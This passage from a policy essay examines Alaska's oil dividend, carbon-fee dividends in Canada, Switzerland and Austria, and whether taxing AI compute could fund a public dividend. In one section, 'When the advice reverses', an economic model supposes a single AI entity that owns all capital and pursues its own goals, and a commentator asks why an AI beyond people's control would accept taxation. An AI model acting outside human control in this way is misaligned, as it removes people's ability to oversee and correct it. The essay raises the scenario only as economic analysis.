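Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar neighbours who get nothing. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states, mostly in the West. They chose the weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment, age structure, education and industries from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend. They then compared the real and synthetic states until 2014. To see how often chance would produce a gap, they ran the same comparison 1,836 times for other states and other starting years.

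About 64% of people had jobs before the dividend. The share with jobs differed between real Alaska and synthetic Alaska by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The share working part-time was 1.8 points (17%) higher in real Alaska, and married women seem to account for much of the increase.

The employment result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Studies of lottery winners imply that payments of this size would lower employment by about 1.7 points, as some people used the money to work less. Jones and Marinescu estimate that the extra spending in local businesses would raise it by about 1.0 point. The net fall of 0.7 points is well within their interval. Their study makes a mass withdrawal from work very unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small loss of jobs from none. The part-time result is somewhat fragile, because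 it shrinks when they use the same comparison states for both outcomes, and again when they match states on the size of their oil industry.

Feinberg and Kuehn, in a 2018 study that Jones and Marinescu discuss, did find that the dividend reduces work. They used year-to-year changes in the dividend and the larger sums that go to larger families. Their method measures how individuals react to the money but misses any jobs that the spending creates across the state, so both findings could be right. In a 2017 survey of Alaskans, 55% said that the dividend had no effect on work, 21% said the effect was positive and 16% said it was negative.

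The dividend is also far too small to live on, at about $3,900 a year for the average family, so the results may be of little use in predicting the effects of a dividend several times larger. Jones and Marinescu answer that lottery winners' responses to money seem to grow in proportion to the sum, with no threshold at which people stop working.

The effect on poverty is larger and easier to see. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated that dividends lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015 and cut the number of poor Alaskans by about a third (Saport, 2017, *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*). Official statistics understate the effect because they record dividend income inaccurately, so Berman (2018) rebuilt family incomes from household data. Berman (2024) found in *A rising tide that lifts all boats* that the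 dividend had lowered the poverty rate of rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, about 15% of the state's children would live in poor families instead of 10%. The effect has weakened since 2000 because the payments have not kept up with inflation.

These estimates compare family incomes with and without the dividend, but don't count what else the state could have done with the money. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 would put another 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *UAA research shows impact of PFD on poverty rates in Alaska* (2016). Paying that $1,000 to everyone costs about $630 million, or between $42,000 and $53,000 for each person it keeps above the line. The money also helps families who stay poor or are just getting by, but most of it goes to people who were never close to poverty.

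Researchers have found that the dividend has little effect on health, good or bad. A New York University study covered by the Juneau Independent found no link between the payments and serious injury or death, a link that critics of cash payments had feared. Another study found that a payment during pregnancy made very little difference to birthweight, according to the American Sociological Association's *Sociologists Estimate the Impact of Alaska’s Universal Cash Payments on Birth Outcomes*.

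### Do recipients press for more oil or lower taxes?

A resource dividend could lead its recipients to lobby for more extraction, but Alaska's formula gives them little reason to, because royalties go into the principal and dividends come out of investment income. If royalties had been twice as high in the year to June 2026, the extra $535 million would raise later draws by about $27 million a year. That is $43 per recipient if all of it went to dividends, and about $7 at the 2025 split.

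Since 2018 the dividend has been more closely linked to oil, because dividends and public services now compete for the same draw from the fund. When oil revenue is high, legislators have more room for dividends. In 2026 war between the United States and Iran pushed up oil prices, and legislators used some of the extra revenue to add $200 to each payment (KSTK, 2026). Under the old formula, a price spike would have made almost no difference to that year's cheque.

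No study seems to have tested whether the dividend increases Alaskans' support for oil drilling. They also have other reasons to support drilling, since oil brings jobs and funds public services. Alaskans don't always seek more money from oil companies, and in 2020 voters rejected a higher tax on the largest North Slope fields by roughly 58% to 42%.

The pull towards low taxes is easier to see. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. When the deficits came, the state cut the dividend instead of bringing back the income tax. Cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend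 to fund government hits middle- and lower-income families hardest. Poorer Alaskans would do better with a full dividend and an income tax, and richer ones with neither, so recipients don't form a single lobby.

The dividend's early supporters hoped that a yearly payment would give Alaskans a stake in the fund and a reason to guard it, as Fortune recounts. By the end of 2025 the fund had earned $114.5 billion, of which the state had paid out $51.4 billion and kept $63.1 billion for the future, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The supporters had hoped for this result, although the constitution would have protected the principal in any case. A stake in the fund can also lead people to demand more from it now. Dunleavy's $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2.4 billion, nearly two-thirds of that year's draw.

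### Why an oil fund saves

Alaska's success comes partly from the nature of oil. A company that dislikes the royalty can stop investing, but it can't move the oil field to another state. Because the world market sets the price, producers can't easily pass the royalty on to drivers, and it comes mainly out of the rent that the field yields. Alaska also owned the land and had legal title to the oil, so it could write the royalty into leases that the companies chose to sign. Barnes, by contrast, had to persuade people that citizens owned the sky.

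Oil also runs out. Royalties are partly the proceeds of selling an asset, and if the state spends them all, later residents will have neither the oil nor the money.

Suppose a state with 625,000 residents earns $1 billion a year from oil for 20 years, after which the field is empty. If it pays out everything, each resident gets $1,600 a year for 20 years and nothing afterwards. If it saves everything, earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out only those earnings, the dividend is $80 in the second year and rises by $80 a year. It reaches $1,600 in the twenty-first year and can stay there for good. But early residents receive less at first, and their total dividends take about 30 years to match those under the first plan.

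Alaska saved part of its oil royalties and spent the rest of its oil money as it came in. The fund makes the state's income steadier. Royalty deposits were $319 million in fiscal 2020, against $844 million when oil cost more than $120 a barrel, according to an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020). The yearly draw from the fund, however, has risen fairly smoothly from $2.7 billion to $3.8 billion since the 2018 law. But a 5% draw can last only if the investments earn about 5% a year after inflation. A few poor decades in the markets would erode the fund even if every legislature kept to the limit.

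Saving makes less sense when the income will continue. Rent from city land, for example, needs no fund, because the next generation can collect its own. Carbon permit revenue is more like oil revenue, because it eventually shrinks too. By Alaska's reasoning, the Sky Trust should have saved part of that revenue while it was large, not only the children's dividends.

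## Carbon charges that paid dividends

Barnes's idea reached Congress about ten years after he first proposed it, but neither chamber voted on it. Canada, Switzerland and Austria passed laws that charged for carbon and sent much of the money back to residents. Switzerland still has both the charge and the payment, Austria has kept only the charge, and Canada has dropped both.

### Bills in Congress

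In September 2008 Barnes asked the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, to adopt his cap and permit auction and return all the money in equal monthly payments. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, put nearly the same plan into the Cap and Dividend Act of April 2009, which would have given everyone with a valid Social Security number an equal share of the proceeds. In December two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins, introduced the CLEAR Act. It would also have auctioned every permit, but paid out three-quarters of the money and kept the rest for clean energy.

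The House had already passed a different bill, Waxman-Markey, by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. That bill also capped emissions, but at first it gave most of the permits away. Local electric utilities would receive 43.75% of the permits for 2012 and 2013 and pass on the value to their customers. This was somewhat better than the windfall for shareholders that Barnes and Breslow had feared, because state regulators could check what the utilities did. Free permits also let the bill's sponsors offer something to each industry and region whose votes they needed, which an equal dividend can't do.

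Waxman-Markey still stalled in the Senate, so comparing the three bills doesn't show that the dividend sank the other two. Van Hollen introduced new versions of his bill six times between 2014 and 2024, and none reached a floor vote. But in 2019 more than 3,500 economists in the United States, including 27 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a carbon tax with all the revenue returned in equal payments.

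### Canada's fuel charge

Canada began charging for the carbon in fuel in 2019, in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. By 2024 the charge applied in every province except Quebec and British Columbia. The rate rose from $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2019 to $80 in 2024, and the government planned to raise it to $170 in 2030. (Amounts for Canada are in Canadian dollars.) Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 rate was about three-fifths of the price in Barnes and Breslow's middle case. A separate system charged large industrial emitters only for emissions above a benchmark.

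The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024) put the proceeds of Canada's federal fuel charge at $13.0 billion for the year to March 2025. Households received 93% of that, or about $450 per person. Each province's residents shared the money raised there, regardless of income. In Ontario the first adult in a household received $140 a quarter, a second adult half as much and each child a quarter as much, according to MoneySense's *What is the Canada Carbon Rebate?* According to the Government of Canada's *Canada Carbon Rebate rural top-up, 2024 and 2025* (2024), a family of four received $1,120 a year in Ontario, $760 in New Brunswick and $1,800 in Alberta, where people use more fossil fuel, and rural families received a fifth more.

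Whether a household came out ahead depends on which costs are counted. The budget officer first compared the rebate with the charge households paid, directly on their own fuel and indirectly through the prices of other goods. On that basis, the average household gained in every province. This is possible because businesses also paid the charge on fuel used to make exports, and households received most of that money too. The budget officer then also counted the wages and investment income that people lose because the charge slows the economy. The table gives the results for 2024–25 in six of the eight provinces.

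| Province | Average rebate per household | Average net effect, cash only | Average net effect with lost income | Poorest fifth, with lost income | Richest fifth, with lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | $984 | +$173 | −$399 | +$322 | −$1,729 |
| Alberta | $1,599 | +$425 | −$213 | +$415 | −$1,379 |
| Saskatchewan | $1,881 | +$664 | −$154 | +$759 | −$2,080 |
| Manitoba | $1,040 | +$296 | −$152 | +$427 | −$1,360 |
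| Nova Scotia | $848 | +$156 | −$238 | +$277 | −$1,237 |
| New Brunswick | $705 | +$116 | −$197 | +$242 | −$988 |

The poorest two-fifths of households gained in all six provinces even after accounting for lost income. The average household lost, mainly because richer households have more wages and investment income to lose. The government returned everything it collected from the charge, but the budget officer estimated that the deficit would still grow by $1.5 billion in 2024–25 because lower incomes would reduce tax revenue.

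The figures for lost income come from an economic model and are much less certain than the rebate. In April 2024 the budget officer's staff discovered that their 2022 and 2023 reports had included the effect of the industrial carbon price as well as the fuel charge. The corrected estimate of lost wages and investment income in 2030 is roughly 40% lower than the 2022 report's, although the two aren't strictly comparable. By then politicians had argued over the old numbers for two years, with supporters quoting the cash result and opponents the result that included lost income, often from the same report.

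The economist Leslie Shiell's *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (2025) also criticises the 2024 report for concentrating on 2030, when the charge would have been more than twice as high. The budget officer's figures for 2030 imply that about 60% of households would lose. Shiell recalculated the results for 2024–25 and found that at least half of households gained in four of the eight provinces, even with lost income included. Shiell adds that every household would have been better off in 2030 than in 2024, but this is a weak argument because incomes would have grown without the charge too. None of these estimates counts the benefits of lower emissions, most of which would go to people in other countries.

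### Switzerland and Austria

Switzerland has had a carbon levy on heating fuels, but not petrol, since 2008. The rate reached 96 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2018 and 120 francs in 2022. About two-thirds of the money goes back to businesses and residents. Every resident, including children, receives the same amount as a discount on compulsory health insurance. In 2019 the discount was 5.35 francs a month, or about 64 francs a year.

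At the 2019 rate the levy added about 0.25 francs to a litre of heating oil, so the discount covered the levy on roughly 260 litres per person. A family of four in a flat that used 800 litres a year would have paid about 200 francs and received 257. The same family in a house that used 2,000 litres would have paid 500. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the levy and the payments. Two years later they approved a climate law that relied on subsidies. The levy remains at 120 francs.

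Austria's charge on petrol, diesel and heating fuels began in October 2022 at €30 per tonne and reached €55 in 2025. Its payment, the *Klimabonus*, reached people by bank transfer or post. The first was €500 for each adult and €250 for each child, but half of each payment was extra help with inflation. In 2024 adults received between €145 and €290, with more for people who lived far from public transport. Even the lowest of these covered the charge on about 1,200 litres of petrol, enough to drive a typical car some 17,000 kilometres. A city resident without a car or a gas boiler therefore received much more than they paid through the charge.

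Austria's *Klimabonus* was easy for recipients to notice, but a new coalition government abolished it in 2025 to reduce the budget deficit, saving about €2 billion a year. The government kept the carbon charge and promised commuters a bigger tax credit instead. The dividend had made the charge fair to poorer households, and without it the charge became an ordinary fuel tax. As with Alaska's cuts, poorer people lost the largest share of their income.

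### Did the payments win support?

Surveys about hypothetical policies often find that people like a carbon tax more if the money is returned to them. Real payments have raised support much less. A team of political scientists surveyed 3,313 people in five Canadian provinces in February 2019, before the fuel charge began, and surveyed them four more times by May 2020. The 899 who answered every time changed their minds very little. Support for carbon pricing in Ontario ended within two points of its starting level, while in Saskatchewan it rose five points to 32%. Opinion changed in much the same way in provinces without the federal rebate.

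Soon after the first rebates, which came as a credit on tax returns, only 55% of surveyed Ontarians and 75% of surveyed Saskatchewan residents knew they had received one. Their average guesses of its size were 32% and 40% too low, respectively. Views of the policy followed party lines instead. By the last round, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with only 13% of Conservative supporters.

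To test whether better information would help, the researchers then showed a random half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock tax return with their own household's rebate on it. Those people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support for carbon pricing didn't change. They also became more likely to think they paid more than they got back, by 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the shift was largest among Conservatives. Perhaps a precise figure of a few hundred dollars seemed small next to a year's fuel bills.

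A parallel survey of 1,050 Swiss residents in December 2019 gave a slightly better result. After a decade of payments, 85% didn't know they received the discount. Half of the sample had to fetch their insurance forms and were shown where the discount appeared. Their support for the existing levy was about 0.19 points higher than the other half's on a four-point scale, a fifth of a standard deviation. But they were no more willing to accept a higher levy, even one that added only 0.03 francs to a litre of heating oil.

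Both experiments tested what people learn from one reminder, and receiving noticeable sums for years may affect them differently. Canada's rebate became larger and more visible after the survey ended. From 2022 the government paid it every quarter, usually straight into bank accounts. Yet support for carbon pricing fell from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*. High inflation in those years may have reduced support by more than the rebate could have raised it.

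The government renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate in early 2024 and tried to explain it better. The share of eligible people who were certain they had received it rose from about two in five in November 2023 to half in March 2024, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?* (2024). Nationally, the share who thought they gained from the scheme rose from 14% to 19%, but 44% still thought they lost. Three-quarters of those who thought they lost wanted to abolish the charge, compared with 9% of those who were satisfied with their rebate. Some of that gap probably exists because people who already disliked the charge were less inclined to believe they gained from it.

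### Why Canada gave it up

Conservative leaders campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and several provincial premiers joined them. By late 2024 the charge had become one of the Liberal government's main political liabilities, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned in early 2025. His successor, Mark Carney, set the charge to zero by regulation from 1 April. The last rebate went out from 22 April, six days before a federal election, and gave a family of four in Alberta $456, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). Parliament removed the charge from the law in March 2026. By then petrol was up to 18 cents a litre cheaper in most provinces than in 2024–25, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent* (2026).

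The same law cut the lowest income tax rate from 15% to 14%, saving a taxpayer up to $420 a year. The C.D. Howe Institute's *From Rebate to Rate Cut* compared the tax cut with the lost rebate and concluded that low-income households lost out, much as Barnes and Breslow would have predicted.

Several causes of the repeal were particular to fuel. Drivers buy petrol every week or two and see its price on large signs. The charge rose every April, giving its opponents a regular occasion to protest, and Ontario made petrol stations put stickers about it on their pumps. The 2022 and 2023 increases came while food and housing prices were also rising fast. Fuel use also differs by region, which set oil-producing provinces against Ottawa. In November 2023 the federal government exempted heating oil, used mostly in the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan, where people mostly heat with gas, then stopped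 handing over the charge on home heating, and most Canadians thought it was right to. A charge on something that households never buy directly would avoid most of these problems.

People also couldn't see how a charge would cut pollution if they got the money back, as Aaron Cosbey explains in Resources' *The End of Canada’s Carbon Price, with Aaron Cosbey*. A charge can still do so because a household that burns less fuel pays less and receives the same rebate. But in the Angus Reid survey 68% of Canadians thought that the charge did not reduce emissions. A levy meant only to share money would be easier to explain than one meant to change behaviour.

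The remaining causes would be a problem for almost any levy that pays a dividend. The cost is spread over thousands of prices and slightly lower wages, so people can't check whether their payment covers it. They have to trust someone's estimate, and in Canada the estimates differed by hundreds of dollars depending on what the budget officer included. Opponents of any levy that might slow investment could also argue that the dividend doesn't cover the full cost.

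The people who gained from Canada's carbon charge did not organise to defend it either. Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, found no grassroots movement in its defence, although its opponents blocked highways. Australia had a carbon price from 2012 and compensated households with tax cuts and help with energy bills, but few people connected these to the price. A new government repealed it soon after the 2013 election. Logg-Scarvell thinks that Canada's clearer link between charge and payment helped its scheme to last longer, but with only two countries it is hard to separate this from the other differences between them. Barnes expected that nobody would dare to take away a universal cheque, but Carney ended Canada's within weeks of taking office and won the election that followed.

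Canada did keep the industrial carbon price, the part of the policy that sent households no cheque. Many large companies had come to accept it, partly because they wanted stable rules, and few voters saw it. In government modelling described in the Parliamentary Budget Officer's report, most of Canada's expected emissions cuts from carbon pricing came from the industrial systems, at a much lower cost to the economy per tonne.

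## How compute differs from the atmosphere

Nobody built the atmosphere, and it can absorb the same amount of carbon whether or not its users pay the charge Barnes proposed. Companies build compute because they expect to earn money from it, so a charge on compute may lead them to build less. Alaska's oil falls somewhere in between, since no company created it but companies had to spend money to find and pump it.

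| | Atmosphere | Alaska's oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fixed | Fixed | Grows as companies build chips and data centres |
| Does use deplete it? | Yes, for centuries | Yes, for good | No |
| First owner | Nobody | The state | Whoever paid for it |
| Can it move abroad? | No | No | Yes |
| What a government could measure | Carbon in fuel | Barrels | Chips, electricity or FLOP |

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, class compute as reproducible capital, meaning capital that people can make more of. They contrast it with fixed factors such as land and warn against heavy taxes on capital that "merely appears fixed in the short run". Compute looks fixed at the moment. The Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix expects the world shortage of memory to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Taxing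 chips heavily during the shortage could still reduce future supply, because companies are deciding now whether to build the factories that would end it, and they will consider the taxes they expect to face. In theory, a surprise levy on existing chips would do no damage because they have already been built. Korinek and Lockwood reject that kind of levy as impractical because owners would regard it as expropriation and investors would expect the government to do it again.

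Compute isn't used up either. Each ton of carbon dioxide leaves less room in the atmosphere for other emissions, whereas a training run occupies some chips for a few months and then frees them for other work. Nobody else can use those chips during the run, but the rental price already reflects that. Using the atmosphere had no such price, which is why Barnes wanted to create one. Alaska's reason for saving its oil revenue applies only in part. Compute won't run out like an oil field, but the high profits from a shortage may disappear when the shortage ends.

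Companies bought the compute they own, so the public can't use Barnes's argument for the sky to claim it. A claim would need another basis, such as the shared knowledge that models learn from, a legal limit that makes permission to train valuable, or harm to other people.

Compute is easier to measure than carbon in one respect, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than sell fuel. But a ton of carbon does about the same damage whoever burns it, while the output of a given chip changes quickly. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that software improvements alone raised the output of one Nvidia chip, the B300, from about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to about 14,000. A fixed charge per chip would have fallen by about 93% per token.

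### A levy and a tax on rent

Suppose a unit of compute is worth building only if it earns at least $10 a year, enough to cover its costs and a normal return. A leading AI developer would earn $30 a year from one unit, and a small weather-forecasting company would earn $12 from another. The table compares a levy of $15 per unit, a levy of $2 per unit and a 75% tax on rent, which here is whatever a unit earns above $10.

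| | Developer keeps | Forecaster keeps | Units worth building | Government raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $30 | $12 | Both | $0 |
| Levy of $15 | $15 | −$3 | Developer's only | $15 |
| Levy of $2 | $28 | $10 | Both | $4 |
| 75% tax on rent | $15 | $10.50 | Both | $16.50 |

The $15 levy takes half of the developer's income and makes the forecaster's unit unprofitable, so the forecaster never builds it. The highest levy that keeps both units in use is $2, which raises only $4 of the $22 in rent. The tax on rent raises more than either levy without putting either unit out of use, because it takes nothing from a unit that only breaks even.

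The government doesn't know the $10, but Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that avoids this problem. The company deducts all its investment at once and deducts no interest, and the government refunds the tax value of any loss. At a rate of 75%, the government in effect pays $7.50 of each unit's $10 cost and takes three-quarters of what the unit earns. It gets $22.50 from the developer and $9 from the forecaster, and after subtracting the $7.50 each time it is left with $15 and $1.50, as in the table, without having to work out a normal return. But if a unit earned only $6, the government would receive $4.50 and lose $3. It would therefore have to send large cheques to AI companies that lose money, including OpenAI, whose losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*).

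A legislature could leave out the refunds, but that would discourage risky projects. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 on a new model, and everyone knows that one will earn $100 and the rest nothing. Each company expects to get back only the $10 it spends, so there is no rent when they invest, even though the winner later seems to have $90 of it. A 75% tax on that $90, with no refunds for the losers, would cut each company's expected income to $3.25, and none of them would invest. Much of what looks like rent in a new industry may only make up for the chance of failure.

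### While people are the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood's case against a compute tax comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should generally avoid taxing the things businesses use to make other things. Suppose a hospital can read its scans with $60 of compute or $80 of technicians' time. A 50% compute tax raises the cost of compute to $90, so the hospital switches to the technicians. The government collects nothing, and society spends $80 of resources on a job that could have taken $60. If the government taxed patients' spending instead, the hospital would still choose the cheaper method.

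They expect the need for new taxes to grow as AI replaces workers. If labour's share of income fell from two-thirds to a tenth, the most that a wage tax could raise in their model would fall from about half of national output to under 10%. This assumes that people cut their hours by about 0.5% when their after-tax pay falls by 1%. They want consumption taxes to take over, because these reach wage earners and shareholders alike and don't discourage investment. They would tax the AI services that households buy, perhaps per token through an ordinary value-added tax, and exempt the ones that businesses buy. They also advise exempting AI development from compute taxes, whereas a training levy would fall entirely on development.

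Their analysis also gives an argument for a modest tax on compute. Consumption taxes may reach a limit because people evade them or find it cheaper to do things at home. Beyond that limit, some tax on the normal return to capital is worth having, because a small one does little harm to investment and moves money from people with a lot of capital to people with none. If the government can't tell rent from a normal return, it should tax the two together at a higher rate than it would choose for the normal return alone. This describes compute fairly well. But the United States has no national consumption tax, so it is far from that limit, and an economist following this reasoning would propose a value-added tax long before a compute levy.

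Weinzierl (2025) writes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly to make the economic system legitimate to the public, and that this legitimacy may be worth more than the lost investment. The argument could support a public dividend from AI even if compute is nothing like a commons. But it supports a tax on AI profits just as well as a tax on compute, and the profits tax would do less to discourage building.

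### When the advice reverses

The advice changes in an economy where AI systems do nearly all the work and also use most of the output themselves, for instance to build more AI. Wages and human spending would then provide little to tax, so governments would have to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a single AI entity that owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live on what the government takes in tax. If the government takes more, people live better now, but the capital that could give them a larger income later grows more slowly, a tradeoff the two economists compare to harvesting.

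The best constant tax rate in their model is 1 − β, where the discount factor β measures how much people value next year's well-being compared with this year's. Economists often put β at about 0.96, meaning next year counts 96% as much as this year. The tax rate is then about 4%.

The result takes only a few lines to derive. People's income in year t is the tax rate, τ, times a capital stock that has grown every year in proportion to 1 − τ. If well-being depends on the logarithm of income, the part of it that the tax affects is ln τ + t × ln(1 − τ). Weighting each year by β^t and adding up all the years gives

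ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

which is largest when τ = 1 − β. The growth rate of the economy drops out, because it adds the same amount whatever the tax.

The 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital, including that year's growth. Suppose $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals. The government takes $4.80, which is 24% of the $20 gain, and $115.20 remains to grow. Korinek and Lockwood get a higher rate, about 11%, in a variant where people dislike large differences in income between years, because people who expect to be much richer later would rather have more now. The first payment is then nearly $13, but the capital grows by only 7% a year instead of 15%, so after about 14 years the lower tax brings in more each year.

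Alaska faces the same choice when it decides how much to draw from its fund, and its 5% limit is close to the harvesting rate. The rule fits poorly with Barnes's priority on future generations, because as β approaches 1, meaning people care about the future almost as much as the present, the tax rate approaches zero and the trust would pay out almost nothing.

Weinzierl doubts that the harvesting model describes a real choice. If people still control the AI, the economy would be so rich that some lost investment would hardly matter. If they don't, he asks why the AI would let them tax it. The model also assumes that the AI entity reinvests the same share of its output however high the tax is, whereas human investors may reinvest less as the tax rises, which is the usual objection to taxing capital.

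### The owners of hardware

Growiec and colleagues ask which incomes will grow, and so which taxes could reduce inequality. In their model, output needs two things that can't replace each other: physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. When one becomes plentiful, the scarcer one earns most of the income.

This effect can be strong. In one version of their formula, hardware and instructions start out equal and each earns half of all income. If AI then increases the supply of instructions tenfold while the hardware stays the same, output rises by only 82%, and the share of income going to the owners of hardware rises from 50% to 91%. With a hundredfold increase, that share reaches 99%. Software earns so little because once a company has copied a model onto every chip in the world, another copy is worth nothing without another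 chip.

This happens once AI can do every essential job. If some essential jobs still need people, wages keep a stable share of income, and only the share going to AI software falls to zero. The model also allows for a period when software companies' share rises sharply before the hardware shortage pushes it down. During that period, a tax on AI services would reduce inequality more than a tax on hardware, because fewer people own the software.

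A levy on compute therefore looks much better in this model than in Korinek and Lockwood's, but the two models measure different things. A large share of income need not be rent. If anyone could build data centres, their owners might receive nine-tenths of all income and still earn only a normal return on an enormous investment, and taxing them would slow construction. Growiec and colleagues' result is a good reason to care who owns the hardware, but whether to tax it depends on how much of its income is rent and who receives that rent.

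### Where the rents are in 2026

Recent company results give a rough idea. The profits in the table are operating profits, before interest and tax.

| Company | What it does | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | August–October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | Makes memory chips | July–September | about $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
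| TSMC | Manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | July–September | $46.7 billion | about $27 billion | 59% |
| Google Cloud | Rents out computing | April–June | $24.8 billion | about $8 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic | Develops models | July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

The profits are largest at the companies that make the hardware. Nvidia spent about $38 billion to earn $115.8 billion in revenue in one quarter. At a 30% operating margin, which would still be healthy, it would have charged customers about $55 billion, so about $60 billion of that revenue looks like rent. Over a year, that comes to about $700 for every American, before subtracting the corporate tax Nvidia already pays. The 30% is only a guess, and part of the excess rewards Nvidia for betting on AI chips years before there was much demand.

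SK hynix has the clearest case of scarcity rent. Its operating margin rose from about 47%, calculated from Nam's figures, to 80% a year later as buyers competed for a limited supply of memory. But memory is a cyclical business, and the company lost money as recently as 2023, so investors may count on years like this one to make up for the bad ones. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports the results of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. More of TSMC's profit is a normal return on its extremely expensive factories, and it also makes chips for Apple's phones and many other products.

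Cloud companies earn less on each dollar of sales, but their margins are rising. Google Cloud's margin was 17.8% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders can't see how much of the margin comes from AI chips and how much from ordinary storage and software. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that the big technology firms sell in most or all AI supply chain markets and also build capacity for their own use. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains models on them, so it can choose, within limits, which part of the business shows the profit.

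Whether model developers earn rents is the most disputed part. In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that the developers were now "capturing all the value", after years in which hardware companies had taken it. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% in a few months. They expected the gains to last because demand for the best models exceeded what any one company could supply. SemiAnalysis knew the product's value as a customer, since it was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year. But a gross margin on inference leaves out the cost of training. So does the 80% margin that Anthropic has quoted more recently, as Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*.

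Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. Compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue between the two quarters, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). The loss included a one-off, non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching donations. Without it, Anthropic would have earned about 8% of revenue, a thin margin compared with its suppliers'. Developers may be investing their rents in the next model, hoping for much larger profits later, but a tax could not collect those future profits today.

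A levy on developers could still reach the suppliers' rents. If chip supply were fixed and a buyer would pay at most $40,000 for a chip, a $4,000 levy on using it would force Nvidia to cut its price to $36,000. This might be the only way for the United States to reach the rents of SK hynix and TSMC, which pay most of their taxes in South Korea and Taiwan. But it works only if nearly every buyer faces the levy. The five leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute, so if the levy covered only their training, suppliers could sell the chips to someone else at almost the same price. Nishball and colleagues also think that Nvidia and TSMC charge less than their customers would pay. If so, the levy would first reduce the customers' gains.

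Competition could also shrink the rents before any government collected them. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how capable AI would have to be to fund an equal payment worth 11% of national income. If the government collected about 15% of the income from AI capital, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can do. If it collected 33%, AI would have to be 3.2 times as productive. Nayebi calls all of this income rent, including the normal return. The required productivity is lower in concentrated markets because they leave more profit to tax. If new rivals pushed prices down, the public would gain as customers instead, though people who use little AI would gain less than they would from a dividend.

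Power and land are the parts of the industry most like a commons. Sites with a grid connection are valuable because they are scarce, and their owners can't move them abroad. Investors noticed this in 2024, when shares in the electricity producer Vistra rose 265%. Growiec and colleagues point out that governments can also measure electricity use with existing meters. But taxing power and land may not raise much money. They cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of national income, a share that has hardly changed for a long time. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. That electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would therefore add only 4% to 7% to the cost of training.

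### Charging for harm

Depletion is one form of harm to other people, and other harms might justify a charge just as well. Economists who oppose taxing inputs still favour charging for damage, because the charge makes companies take account of the harm they do to others. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they leave this reason for taxing AI out of their analysis, so their objection to a compute tax doesn't settle whether such harm could justify one.

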